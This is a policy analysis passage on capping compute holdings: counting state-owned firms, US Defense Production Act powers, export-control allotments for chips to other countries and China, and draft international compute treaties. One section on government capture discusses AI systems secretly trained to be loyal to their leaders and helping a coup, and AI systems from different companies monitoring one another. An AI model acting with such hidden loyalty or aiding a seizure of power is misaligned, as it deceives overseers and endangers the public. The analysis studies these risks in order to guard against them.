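The Commission concluded that CGN was not independent of SASAC, and added together the sales of all the energy companies under SASAC's control. The total was well over the threshold. ChemChina, a chemicals group that owns several oil refineries, alone had sales of more than €250 million in the EU, although it was not involved in the power stations.

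The test depends mainly on what a state could do, so the Commission didn't have to show that SASAC had given CGN an order about Hinkley Point. This suits a compute cap, because a government might leave its companies alone for years and then direct all of them in a crisis.

To see the effect, imagine a country with 100 units of compute and a 20% cap on each holder. Three companies that one foreign government controls own 9, 8 and 7 units there. Each is far below the limit, but together they have 24%. They could comply by selling four units to unrelated companies in the country. If they moved chips abroad instead, they would have to move five, because the national total would shrink as well:

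(24 − 5) ÷ (100 − 5) = 20%.

Someone would have to decide how many chips each of the three companies gives up. The regulator could divide the reduction in proportion to their holdings, or let the companies decide among themselves. If the foreign government decided for them, that would be quite good evidence that the regulator was right to count them together.

The EDF decision is a weaker precedent than it first appears, because the European Commission combined the companies only to decide whether it could review the deal. When it assessed the effects on competition, it left open which Chinese companies to count, because it saw no problem whichever it chose. Gide (2016), a law firm, noted that the Commission had nevertheless analysed other Chinese state companies' activities, and that doing so could complicate later deals. The Commission cleared this deal without conditions, so the companies'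 combined size did not force them to sell anything, whereas a compute cap would.

A compute cap would also need to count more companies than the Commission did. The Commission added up only energy companies, but a state oil company can buy the same AI chips as a state telephone company. The Commission also didn't decide whether to include companies under provincial governments, because the central government's companies were enough to pass the threshold. That question could matter a lot for compute, since Chinese local governments have built their own AI data centres. If the law left out provincial companies, a national government could stay under the limit by moving chips to its provinces.

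Strict counting could produce odd results in the United States. Under Senator Sanders's proposal, the federal government's half-share of AI companies might give it enough influence to coordinate their plans. A regulator that applied the Commission's test to American companies might then have to treat them all as one holder, with a combined share far above any plausible limit, although that seems to be an accurate description of the situation.

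### State-backed compute abroad

A domestic regulator has no authority over chips that a foreign government keeps in its own country. The United States could not order China Mobile to sell a data centre in Inner Mongolia. In the earlier example, Country A's cap divides 75 units among its five firms but does not limit how much Country B can build.

A cap can still reach domestic companies that own or use chips abroad. Stargate UAE shows why it should count both ownership and use. If G42 owned the chips and OpenAI used them, an American cap on ownership would miss them, because G42 is outside American jurisdiction and OpenAI would own none of them. An American company that had reached its ownership limit could therefore ask a Gulf fund to buy the next 100,000 chips, then rent them from the fund. A separate limit on use would count those chips towards the American company's share and remove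 most of the advantage of this arrangement.

Neither limit would affect the foreign state's ownership. The state could end the lease, or perhaps take control of the building, and use the chips itself. An American company could therefore comply with its cap and still lose control of a data centre in Abu Dhabi during a serious dispute between the two governments.

The capping government has more influence before the chips leave the country. The United States has refused or limited sales of advanced chips, sometimes based on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered, though China increasingly makes its own. But these restrictions limit countries, and they work through control over supply.

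### What a government can commandeer

In the United States, private compute matters far more than public compute. The five hyperscalers together own more than 10 million H100-equivalents, at least forty times what Solstice would have. The important question for a cap is how much of this private compute the government could use.

The main law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services, and to put them ahead of other work, when this promotes national defence. If the president used it for cloud computing, Amazon or Microsoft might have to serve the Pentagon before other customers. A company such as Anthropic, which rents nearly all its compute, could lose access to chips without receiving any order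 itself.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The president must also find that the government couldn't otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. Advanced AI chips could plausibly meet both conditions when demand is high. Because the president makes the findings, they are not much of an obstacle to a president determined to act.

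Title I gives the government priority as a customer but doesn't transfer ownership of the chips. Title II of the original Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power.

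An American president could therefore probably use the Act to get compute ahead of other customers, but not to confiscate a data centre. Other laws may go further. The Communications Act allows the president to take control of wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, with compensation for the owners, but it is unclear whether a data centre would count. China's government has broader powers. Its National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since 2010, obliges organisations and individuals to accept the requisition of civilian resources once the state has ordered a mobilisation.

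Priority contracts could defeat the purpose of a cap. If Country A's five firms hold 15 units each, all comply with a 20% limit. Suppose the government then orders each firm to reserve a third of its chips for federal work. The government now directs 25 units, a third of the national stock, and has become the largest user in the country without buying a chip. A cap on use could prevent this if it counted compute under compulsory contracts as the government's own. Congress would have to write that rule into the law, and would probably want an exception for wars.

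The Act also gives the government gentler ways to gain influence. Title III allows loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies for industries important to national defence. The Defense Department requested about $30 billion in total under the Act for the 2027 financial year. That request may not include any money for AI, but an administration could use the same powers to help pay for data centres. A pending House bill would let the official who manages the Act's fund demand a first claim on a borrower's collateral, ahead of all other lenders. If the collateral were chips and the borrower went bankrupt, the government could end up owning the chips.

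Title VII of the Act also lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among private companies and recruit industry executives for a reserve that it can call into government service. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust lawsuits. Several capped companies could therefore coordinate their use of compute with official approval, without any of them buying or renting another chip.

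All but a few permanent sections of the Act expire unless Congress renews them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so Congress has regular opportunities to change it. Those sections lapsed between October and November 2025, and their latest known expiry date was 30 September 2026. Congress had presumably extended them again by 22 October, when President Trump invoked the Act to support the oil industry (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

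The pending House bill, which a committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would narrow Title I. The president could use the priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill would also bar the government from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. The time limit might restrict the president more than the list of emergencies, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

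### Are several companies harder to capture than one?

Supporters of a cap might accept all this and reply that a government would still find five companies harder to control than one. Forethought gives several reasons to agree. If one AI project is far ahead, outsiders may be unable to tell whether its leaders have trained its AI systems to be secretly loyal to those leaders. The people best able to check would work for the project, and the AI systems helping them might have the same secret loyalty. If several projects were at a similar level, each could examine the others' systems, and a government could have systems from different companies monitor one another. Companies that compete for customers also have more reason to share their best models, which makes it harder for a few officials to keep those models for themselves.

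These arguments are mostly about the number of capable AI projects, and a compute cap does not guarantee several. Forethought expects that once AI systems are better than human experts at AI research, the leading project could improve its algorithms much faster than its rivals. A company with a fifth of the chips might then have by far the best AI. The cap would slow it down a little by limiting how many AI systems it could run to do research.

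How much protection the extra companies provide also depends on how many of them a would-be autocrat needs. Suppose each company would agree to an improper request with probability *p*, and that they all decide independently. The chance that at least one of *n* companies agrees is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

while the chance that all of them agree is *p*ⁿ. The table compares a single company with five equal ones.

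| Companies whose help the leader needs | Chance if each is 30% likely to agree | Chance if each is 70% likely to agree |
|---|---|---|
| The only company | 30% | 70% |
| Any one of five | 83% | 99.8% |
| Any three of five | 16% | 84% |
| All five | 0.2% | 17% |

If a leader needs most of the country's compute and companies tend to refuse, splitting one company into five roughly halves the danger. If companies tend to comply, a leader is more likely to persuade three of the five than to persuade the original company. And if one company's compute is enough, the split gives the leader more companies to ask. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a leader may not need everyone to cooperate.

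A cap does help with this last problem by limiting what any one company can offer. Under a 20% cap, a leader with one willing company would have a fifth of the national stock, and the other four companies could use their compute against the attempt. That could be decisive, but only if they noticed in time and the government hadn't already reserved their chips.

The assumption that companies decide independently is the weakest part of the calculation. They would face the same laws, courts and threats to their federal contracts. In the extreme case, where all five do whatever their lawyers say a priority order requires, they act like one company and the chance returns to 30%. Shared courts can also help the companies, because one company's win in court may protect the rest.

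Advanced AI could make it easier for a government to pressure many companies at once. Forethought observes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. A president who wanted to pressure ten companies today would need many lawyers, tax inspectors and investigators, some of whom might object. If AI systems could do this work, investigating ten companies might take little more effort than investigating one. This is speculative, but it would weaken the case for dispersion around the time a cap mattered most.

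On balance, a cap probably makes a government's task harder, as long as companies have a real right to refuse. Several of Forethought's other proposals would strengthen that right. Contracts could bar governments from using AI to help with a coup, in terms that officials could not change by themselves. The military could buy AI systems from several independent projects. Developers could tell legislators from all the major parties who is using large amounts of compute and for what. Legislators would have to cooperate with these measures and pass some of them before a crisis.

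A government could also end the dispersion by merging AI development into one project. Forethought notes that a congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and that the government might merge development to improve security or combine compute. This could have benefits, such as less racing between companies and better protection against theft, but Forethought thinks it would significantly raise the risk of a coup. An ordinary cap on companies wouldn't prevent the merger, because each company could keep its chips, within its limit, while a single federal office decided what to run on them.

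## How has the United States already rationed compute by country?

The United States can limit how much compute other countries get because most advanced AI chips depend on American technology. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's best chips, but American export law still covers the chips if their design or production used certain American software, technology or equipment. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used this power to keep advanced chips from China. In 2025 and 2026 it issued three rules that set numerical limits on what foreign countries and companies could have.

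An export limit can cover buyers that a domestic cap tends to miss. Exporters may need a licence whether the buyer is a ministry, a state investment fund or a private company, so the United States can apply a single limit to all buyers in a foreign country.

The rules measure compute in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, using whichever precision gives the highest score. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is a little over 15,800.

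### A fixed amount for each country

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule was probably the closest any government has come to allotting compute by country. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed called it a "global rationing system" and compared it to the one the Allied Powers ran in the First World War.

The rule sorted the world into three tiers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation, lists the United States and 18 partners in the top tier, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could buy as many chips as they liked for use there. The bottom tier contained Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, and BIS would refuse chip exports to them by default. Every other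 country was in the middle tier.

Each middle-tier country got a base allotment of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its allotment and then refuse them. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, converts the allotment into 49,901 H100s. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its allotment by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with America's.

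India, with more than a billion people, got the same base allotment as Yemen. The allotment was also fixed, so it would have been a shrinking share of the world's compute. It equalled about 0.25% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered by the end of 2025. If the world's stock kept tripling every year, it would equal less than 0.03% by the end of 2027. The same allotment would cover fewer chips as chips improved. CSIS calculates that it would cover only about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

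The allotment left out a lot of compute. BIS would count only the chips it licensed from January 2025, which excluded any that a country already had. It also wouldn't count the first 1,700 or so H100s that each buyer ordered in a year, which needed no licence. The largest omission was the chips of companies that BIS had approved in advance, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains. Once approved, these companies received their own allotments and stopped using up their host country's.

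### Larger limits for trusted companies

Companies could apply for two kinds of trusted status. National status allowed a company to build up a stock of chips in one named country. A company based in a middle-tier country could apply for it if its government had an arrangement with the United States. Universal status was open only to companies from top-tier countries and let them build in most of the world. Both required strict security, regular reports on chip locations, and the removal of certain Chinese equipment from the supply chain.

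The rule assigned each company to the country where it, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters. An Emirati company with a data centre in Paris therefore still counted as Emirati and couldn't use the exemption for French companies.

A company with universal status had to keep at least 75% of its compute in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. If such a company was headquartered in the United States, it also had to keep at least half its compute there. Compute was measured in TPP and included chips owned by the company's parent companies and subsidiaries. The rules did not limit how many chips the company could have in total.

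The limits were very uneven. A company with five million H100s could have placed 7% of them, or 350,000, in a single middle-tier country, seven times that country's base allotment.

| What the limit covers | Approximate limit in H100s |
|---|---|
| One buyer's licence-free orders in a year | 1,700 |
| One middle-tier country's base allotment, 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| The same allotment after an agreement with the United States | 100,000 |
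| One company with national status, in one country, by the end of 2025 | 100,000 |
| One company with national status, in one country, by 2027 | 320,000 |
| A company with universal status and five million H100s, in one middle-tier country | 350,000 |

A company's 7% limit would also have grown with its fleet. If the hypothetical company had tripled its fleet to 15 million H100s, it could have put 1.05 million of them in the same country, or 21 times the base allotment. Any company with universal status and more than about 713,000 H100s could have put more chips in a middle-tier country than the base allotment allowed everyone else.

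A middle-tier country could therefore have hosted far more compute than its allotment. Suppose its government signed an agreement with the United States, two local companies gained national status and the company with five million H100s built as much as it could. The country could then have had about 1.1 million H100s by 2027:

100,000 + (2 × 320,000) + 350,000 = 1,090,000.

In practice, the allotment limited only compute that the United States hadn't arranged to supervise. A middle-tier government that wanted more had to accept American conditions or let foreign companies own the chips.

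Countries that hosted the chips couldn't use them freely. Trusted companies needed permission to train the most advanced models outside the top tier, or to rent out compute for such training to companies based outside it. CSIS says the rule aimed to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier. Trusted companies also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing their chips. BIS evidently saw a risk that a host country might take them, although it is hard to see how a company's procedures would stop a determined government.

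By contrast, each American company had to keep half of its compute at home. If the five hyperscalers, with 71% of the world's AI compute, had all held universal status, at least 35.5% of the world total would have had to stay in the United States, where the American government could reach it.

### Objections to the allotments

The rule put Poland and the Baltic states in the middle tier, and they were among the countries most likely to feel insulted. They are NATO members and have strongly supported American security policy, especially since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. CSIS suggests that even close allies may have missed the top tier if the United States doubted they could enforce export controls or thought chips might reach China through them.

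Malaysia had the most to lose. CSIS cites projections by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Malaysia's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. Much of this capacity was for foreign tenants, including ByteDance, which expected to lease 628 megawatts. The American cloud company Oracle was planning to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably put the company over the 7% limit.

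Defenders of the rule could reply that it changed little, since the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, the top tier as a whole had more than three-quarters, and few middle-tier countries were likely to compete at the frontier. CSIS answers that people resent being forbidden to try, even when they were unlikely to succeed. It warns that middle-tier countries might work together on their own, less advanced chips and software to depend less on the United States.

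The rule also restricted exports of advanced models' weights (the numbers that training produces), but exempted models that developers published openly. CSIS thought this would push middle-tier countries towards open models, where Chinese developers were strong.

How strong these objections are depends on whether a country can buy suitable chips elsewhere. CSIS judged that Huawei was at least one or two generations behind Nvidia and couldn't replace it in the short term, so a middle-tier government might have complied even if it was angry. Over time, though, the allotments would have given the country's companies more reason to look for another supplier, and Huawei more time to become one.

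Some countries would have gained from the rule. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the rule would have let them make small purchases without one. CSIS thought the United Arab Emirates would welcome the clearer rules.

### From allotments to individual deals

Most companies didn't have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it and would write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The country allotments therefore never had a real test, so nobody knows whether BIS could have kept an accurate count for so many countries or whether their governments would have tolerated the limits.

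In the meantime, the administration approved large sales one at a time, including sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to Humain and G42. If these were GB300s, each company could buy about 2.7 times as much compute as the Diffusion Rule had allotted its whole country, not counting any extra allowed through an agreement or trusted status. Individual deals give the United States more bargaining power, but other countries can't predict what they will be allowed to buy.

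BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the agency removed the tiers, the controls on model weights, the exemption for small orders and the trusted status for data centres. BIS kept the provision that extends American controls to foreign-made chips anywhere in the world.

It also kept an exemption for companies that make or store products containing advanced chips. This exemption depends on ownership as well as headquarters, because it excludes any company that a government other than the US government owns or controls.

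### Half of what American customers bought

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on China. It had refused licences for advanced chips by default, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both conditions. The H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but more memory. Nvidia's newer B200 doesn't qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

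The rule also contains a volume limit:

The United States has capped the aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of a chip model exported to China and Macau at 50% of the aggregate TPP of the same model shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

The count for American customers starts when the chip first goes on sale to them and ends when the exporter applies for a licence. Both counts cover the same chip, so the limit is effectively one H200 for China for every two in the United States, or at most a third of the two countries' combined purchases.

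The limit on H200s is very different from limiting China to half of America's compute. Newer American chips don't raise it, and Huawei's chips don't count toward it. Each product also has a separate limit, so China's total allowance grows when BIS agrees to license another chip.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, estimated the effect in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, and CNAS assumed that 85% had gone to American customers. Half of those is 850,000, and adding AMD's chip brought the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS expected this total to change little afterward, because American customers had mostly moved on to newer chips. If BIS also licensed every other chip that qualified, China could buy about 2.3 million H200-equivalents.

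Even at the smaller figure, buying the full 890,000 would have almost doubled the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. CNAS estimated that this purchase would nearly equal all the compute OpenAI had deployed worldwide at that time, though by Epoch AI's later estimate it would be about half of OpenAI's total.

The administration argued that controlled sales would help the American technology industry. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler says that export controls should change as technology does. The government would also profit from a 25% tariff that President Trump placed on these chips. It can collect the tariff because the chips have to pass through the United States for independent testing before they go to China.

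CNAS opposed the sales because it thought they would erode America's main advantage in AI, but it accepted that the American lead would keep growing if exports stayed fixed while American compute tripled every year. The volume limit can't guarantee that exports stay fixed, because the administration may change the rule or approve exports above the threshold.

The other conditions look harder to enforce. An exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. CNAS points out that TSMC makes the H200 on the same Taiwanese production lines as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, and that TSMC's head had described capacity as "about three times short" of demand. With capacity that short, almost any chip made for China would take the place of one that another customer wanted.

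The rule also bars military users, but CNAS doubts that Chinese cloud companies would screen their customers honestly if the Communist Party wanted them not to. It cites research finding that nearly three-quarters of the organisations with several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. Chinese law can also require companies to help the military. If BIS can't control who uses the chips inside China, the volume limit matters more than the ban on military users, because it limits how many chips the Chinese state could use.

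The ceiling was a poor predictor of China's purchases because the Chinese government was discouraging them. CNAS reported in January that customs officials had apparently told agents that H200s couldn't enter the country. The government had also told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary", while reportedly considering exceptions for research and universities. CNAS thought this ambiguity might help China bargain with the United States and protect demand for Huawei's chips.

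### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The January rule continued to apply the headquarters test outside China. BIS would consider an application to send H200s to ByteDance in Beijing, but by default would refuse one for ByteDance's own data centre in Malaysia. ByteDance could avoid this by renting the chips from a Malaysian company.

BIS restricted this kind of arrangement in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its limits on physical shipments.

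Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That threshold is about 750 H100s or 200 GB300s. The restriction also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, such as a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company.

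ByteDance was reportedly using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia, which would be more than 45 times the threshold even if they were no faster than H100s. Under the new rule, data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts compute that a company uses only to run a commercial recommender system, such as one that picks videos. This exemption might cover some of ByteDance's work for TikTok, but not training a general-purpose model on the same machines.

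To stop companies from splitting their work to stay under the threshold, BIS adds together data centres that are linked and share workloads. The threshold still seems to allow smaller rentals at separate sites. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of 50 unconnected data centres, it would have 35,000 without crossing the threshold at any of them. This would be a poor way to train one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but it could work quite well for serving customers.

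The headquarters test is easier to apply than fully investigating who controls a company, and it works well for subsidiaries. It works less well when a company is controlled from outside the country where it is headquartered. A Chinese state fund could own 40% of a Singaporean company and have much influence over it, yet the company's headquarters would still be in Singapore. BIS expects exporters to keep records of whether a data centre has checked its customers' direct and indirect owners, so exporters might notice such a stake, but it is less clear whether they would then need a licence.

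The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted to unauthorised users. It restores earlier licence requirements for many other countries. None of the five has an allotment. BIS considers each application separately and looks at how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with the United States.

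Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the new requirement in the five countries, as long as the exporter reports monthly what it has sent and to whom. Amazon could therefore fill a Malaysian data centre with chips that a Malaysian competitor would need a licence to buy. American officials may reasonably trust Amazon more, but the Malaysian government could seize Amazon's chips just as easily.

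### What China gets without a licence

Rationing works only on chips that the supplier controls, and China makes some of its own. In January 2026 CNAS combined two forecasts of Chinese production for that year. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make 300,000 of its 910C chips, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 of them and 100,000 of the newer 910D. CNAS converted these forecasts to roughly 230,000 and 550,000 H200-equivalents, which average about 390,000.

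If CNAS was right, China would make nearly eight times as much AI compute in one year as the Diffusion Rule's base allotment for a middle-tier country. That output would still be small compared with American holdings, since Google alone owned roughly 13 times as much at the end of 2025.

Chinese production may depend on foreign suppliers. The lower forecast assumes that Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. AI chips need this memory to move data quickly, and American export rules restrict it too. SK Hynix of South Korea supplies about 60% of the world market. CNAS warns that Chinese output could be much higher if China secures enough of this memory, and American export limits would then matter less every year.

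According to CNAS, researchers discovered in 2024 that Huawei had probably used a front company, Sophgo, to obtain nearly three million chips for its 910B processors from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Counting these chips as Chinese production would overstate what China's own factories can make.

China also gets chips through smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about three-quarters of what CNAS thought China could legally buy under the H200 limit. The top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom, so the United States doesn't know how many chips China has, even though it can state precisely how many it will license. CSIS thinks the Diffusion Rule's allotments were partly a response to smuggling. With fewer spare chips in middle-tier countries, fewer could be smuggled to China.

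### The supplier's own compute

None of the three rules limited how much compute the United States could have. The Diffusion Rule put the country in the top tier and made trusted American companies keep half their chips at home. Under the H200 rule, American purchases can only raise the limit on Chinese purchases. The remote-access rule exempts American companies from its new requirement in the five countries.

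Rationing can even increase the supplier's share. Suppose Country A and its companies have 75 of the world's 100 units of compute. Country B has the other 25, having made five and bought 20 from Country A's chipmakers. If Country A had let Country B buy only ten, and the chipmakers had sold the other ten to Country A's companies, Country A would have 85 units and Country B would have 15. Country B's government could draw on 40% less compute, and Country A's government could draw on more. If Country B had made all 25 units itself, the limit would have had no effect.

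A few countries could try to limit American compute in return. American companies rely on factories in Taiwan, chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea. The Diffusion Rule put all three in its top tier, perhaps partly because the United States needs their cooperation, so they had the least reason to retaliate. Most countries have no such leverage and could limit American compute only if the United States agreed.

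## What would a treaty limiting each nation's compute look like?

The United States and other powerful countries could sign a treaty limiting their own compute. It could set a single ceiling for every government and company, or give each country its own allotment, for example 14 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 2 million for China. Alternatively, the countries that supply advanced chips could form a club and sell only to members that accept its conditions.

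Researchers have published drafts of a common ceiling on compute and of a chip club. Nobody seems to have proposed a treaty with national allotments, although only allotments would directly limit how much compute each government could access. The closest precedent is the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the total tonnage of each signatory's battleships.

### One ceiling for everyone

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a draft treaty whose members would ban any AI system, "civilian or military", that took more than 10²⁴ FLOPs to train. Developers of systems above 10²¹ FLOPs would have to show that they were following suitable safety and security rules.

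One definition in Miotti's draft needs revising because it counts only 32-bit operations, while developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Read literally, it would let a developer do a very large training run that hardly counted towards the ceiling.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOPs and adds several other limits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same numbers.

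| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOPs | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOPs | Ban |
| Other training with more than 10²² FLOPs | Advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOPs | No approval necessary |
| Keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

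The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, whatever their size. Miotti's treaty would ban training, possessing or using any model above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were 50 to 100 such models in mid-2025, so Miotti's ban would have been very disruptive even then.

Scher and colleagues set the monitoring threshold at 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that many. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their theoretical speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOPs and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore train small models but would struggle to break the main limit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on a job, so a company couldn't avoid monitoring by dividing 160 chips in one building into ten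 sets.

Under the MIRI draft, each government would promise to obey the limits and to make everyone under its jurisdiction obey them. The draft reaches much further than American antitrust law, which exempts the federal government. Governments would have to declare their own data centres, although inspectors might use less intrusive methods at sensitive ones. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

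The limits would be the same for every country, but the United States and China would have more power to change them. They would be the first members of the governing council, and either could veto its decisions. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 15-member council with ten elected seats. The newer version would probably be easier for the two leading AI powers to accept, but harder for other countries.

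In both drafts, the rules on training and chips don't assign any country a share of the world's compute, and a common ceiling would do little to change the shares countries already have. If 16 H100s take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOPs, 1,000 take about 12 days. About 72% of the world's compute, or 14.4 million H100-equivalents, is located in the United States, and about 10%, or 2 million, is in China. With the inspectors' approval, the United States could do about 14,000 of these 12-day runs at once, and China about 2,000.

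Under a common ceiling on training, neither country could train a bigger model than the other, but the United States could still run about seven times as many copies. Forethought's worry about concentrated power is largely about the number of copies, so the ceiling would help only by keeping models from becoming capable enough for many copies to concentrate power.

One clause in the MIRI draft could affect how many chips countries hold. It would let the council limit the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, while allowing replacements and modest growth. The limit is meant to stop any country from building up enough spare compute to leave the agreement and quickly develop superintelligence. But the clause has no rule for dividing the chips, so the richest buyers might outbid the rest.

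A fixed ceiling also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the FLOPs needed to reach a given level of ability fall about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the ceiling three years from now would match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs today, about nine times what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that, for this reason, a training ceiling alone would not pause AI development. Under Miotti's proposal, members would review the ceiling at least once a year and could lower it. Scher and colleagues would go further and ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI.

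### A club for chip buyers

A club of countries could limit compute by restricting chip sales. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't comply with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Under the agreement, a new International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and check whether each country applies them to its developers. Members could sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed. A country that failed could import them later if it improved.

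Belfield would build up to this in stages. A registry would first track every advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it. Members would then record who was responsible for each chip at every step, so that investigators could find out who had let it go missing. Later chips might include hardware that confirmed their location or let members switch them off remotely. In the final stage, members would withhold chips from countries outside the system.

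The club wouldn't need many founders, because the most advanced chips depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield also argues that countries can't get around the agreement by stockpiling chips, since they go out of date within a few years. A country that lost access to new ones would gradually fall behind.

The agreement would cover both state-backed and private compute. If a country failed the agency's checks, its ministries would have as much trouble importing chips as its companies. But the agreement would set no numerical limit, so a member in good standing could buy as many chips as it could afford, and the United States could keep its 72% share. The American AI Diffusion Rule was closer to a system of national allotments because it combined similar conditions with an amount for each country.

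Belfield acknowledges several drawbacks. The agreement would encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it, as some countries resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty for letting only some countries have nuclear weapons. China might see it as hostile, especially since Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and leave China out.

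Some of Belfield's replies have weakened since 2024. He described smuggling as relatively small, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the compute in China, the main target of the controls. He also argued that the agreement would be kinder to China than the existing export rules because it offered a way to regain access. Since January 2026, however, the United States has been willing to consider selling H200s to China without an agreement, so China would gain less by accepting the club's conditions.

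### Shares for each country

No published proposal seems to divide the world's compute among countries by treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the main international proposals, including Belfield's, and describes new agencies, pauses and safety treaties but no national shares of compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer by listing limits on chip production and quotas on compute use among the tools for a global pause, but its aim is to prevent dangerous training runs, not to balance one country against another.

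That aim probably explains why shares are missing. If one dangerous model anywhere could kill everyone, it doesn't matter much whether the country that trains it has 5% of the world's compute or 50%. Shares matter more to people who fear that one government will become much more powerful than the others.

Shares are also harder to negotiate than a common ceiling, because raising one country's share means lowering another's. Finke imagines relaxing a ceiling in steps as AI becomes safer, and every country could benefit from each step.

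### The battleship ratio of 1922

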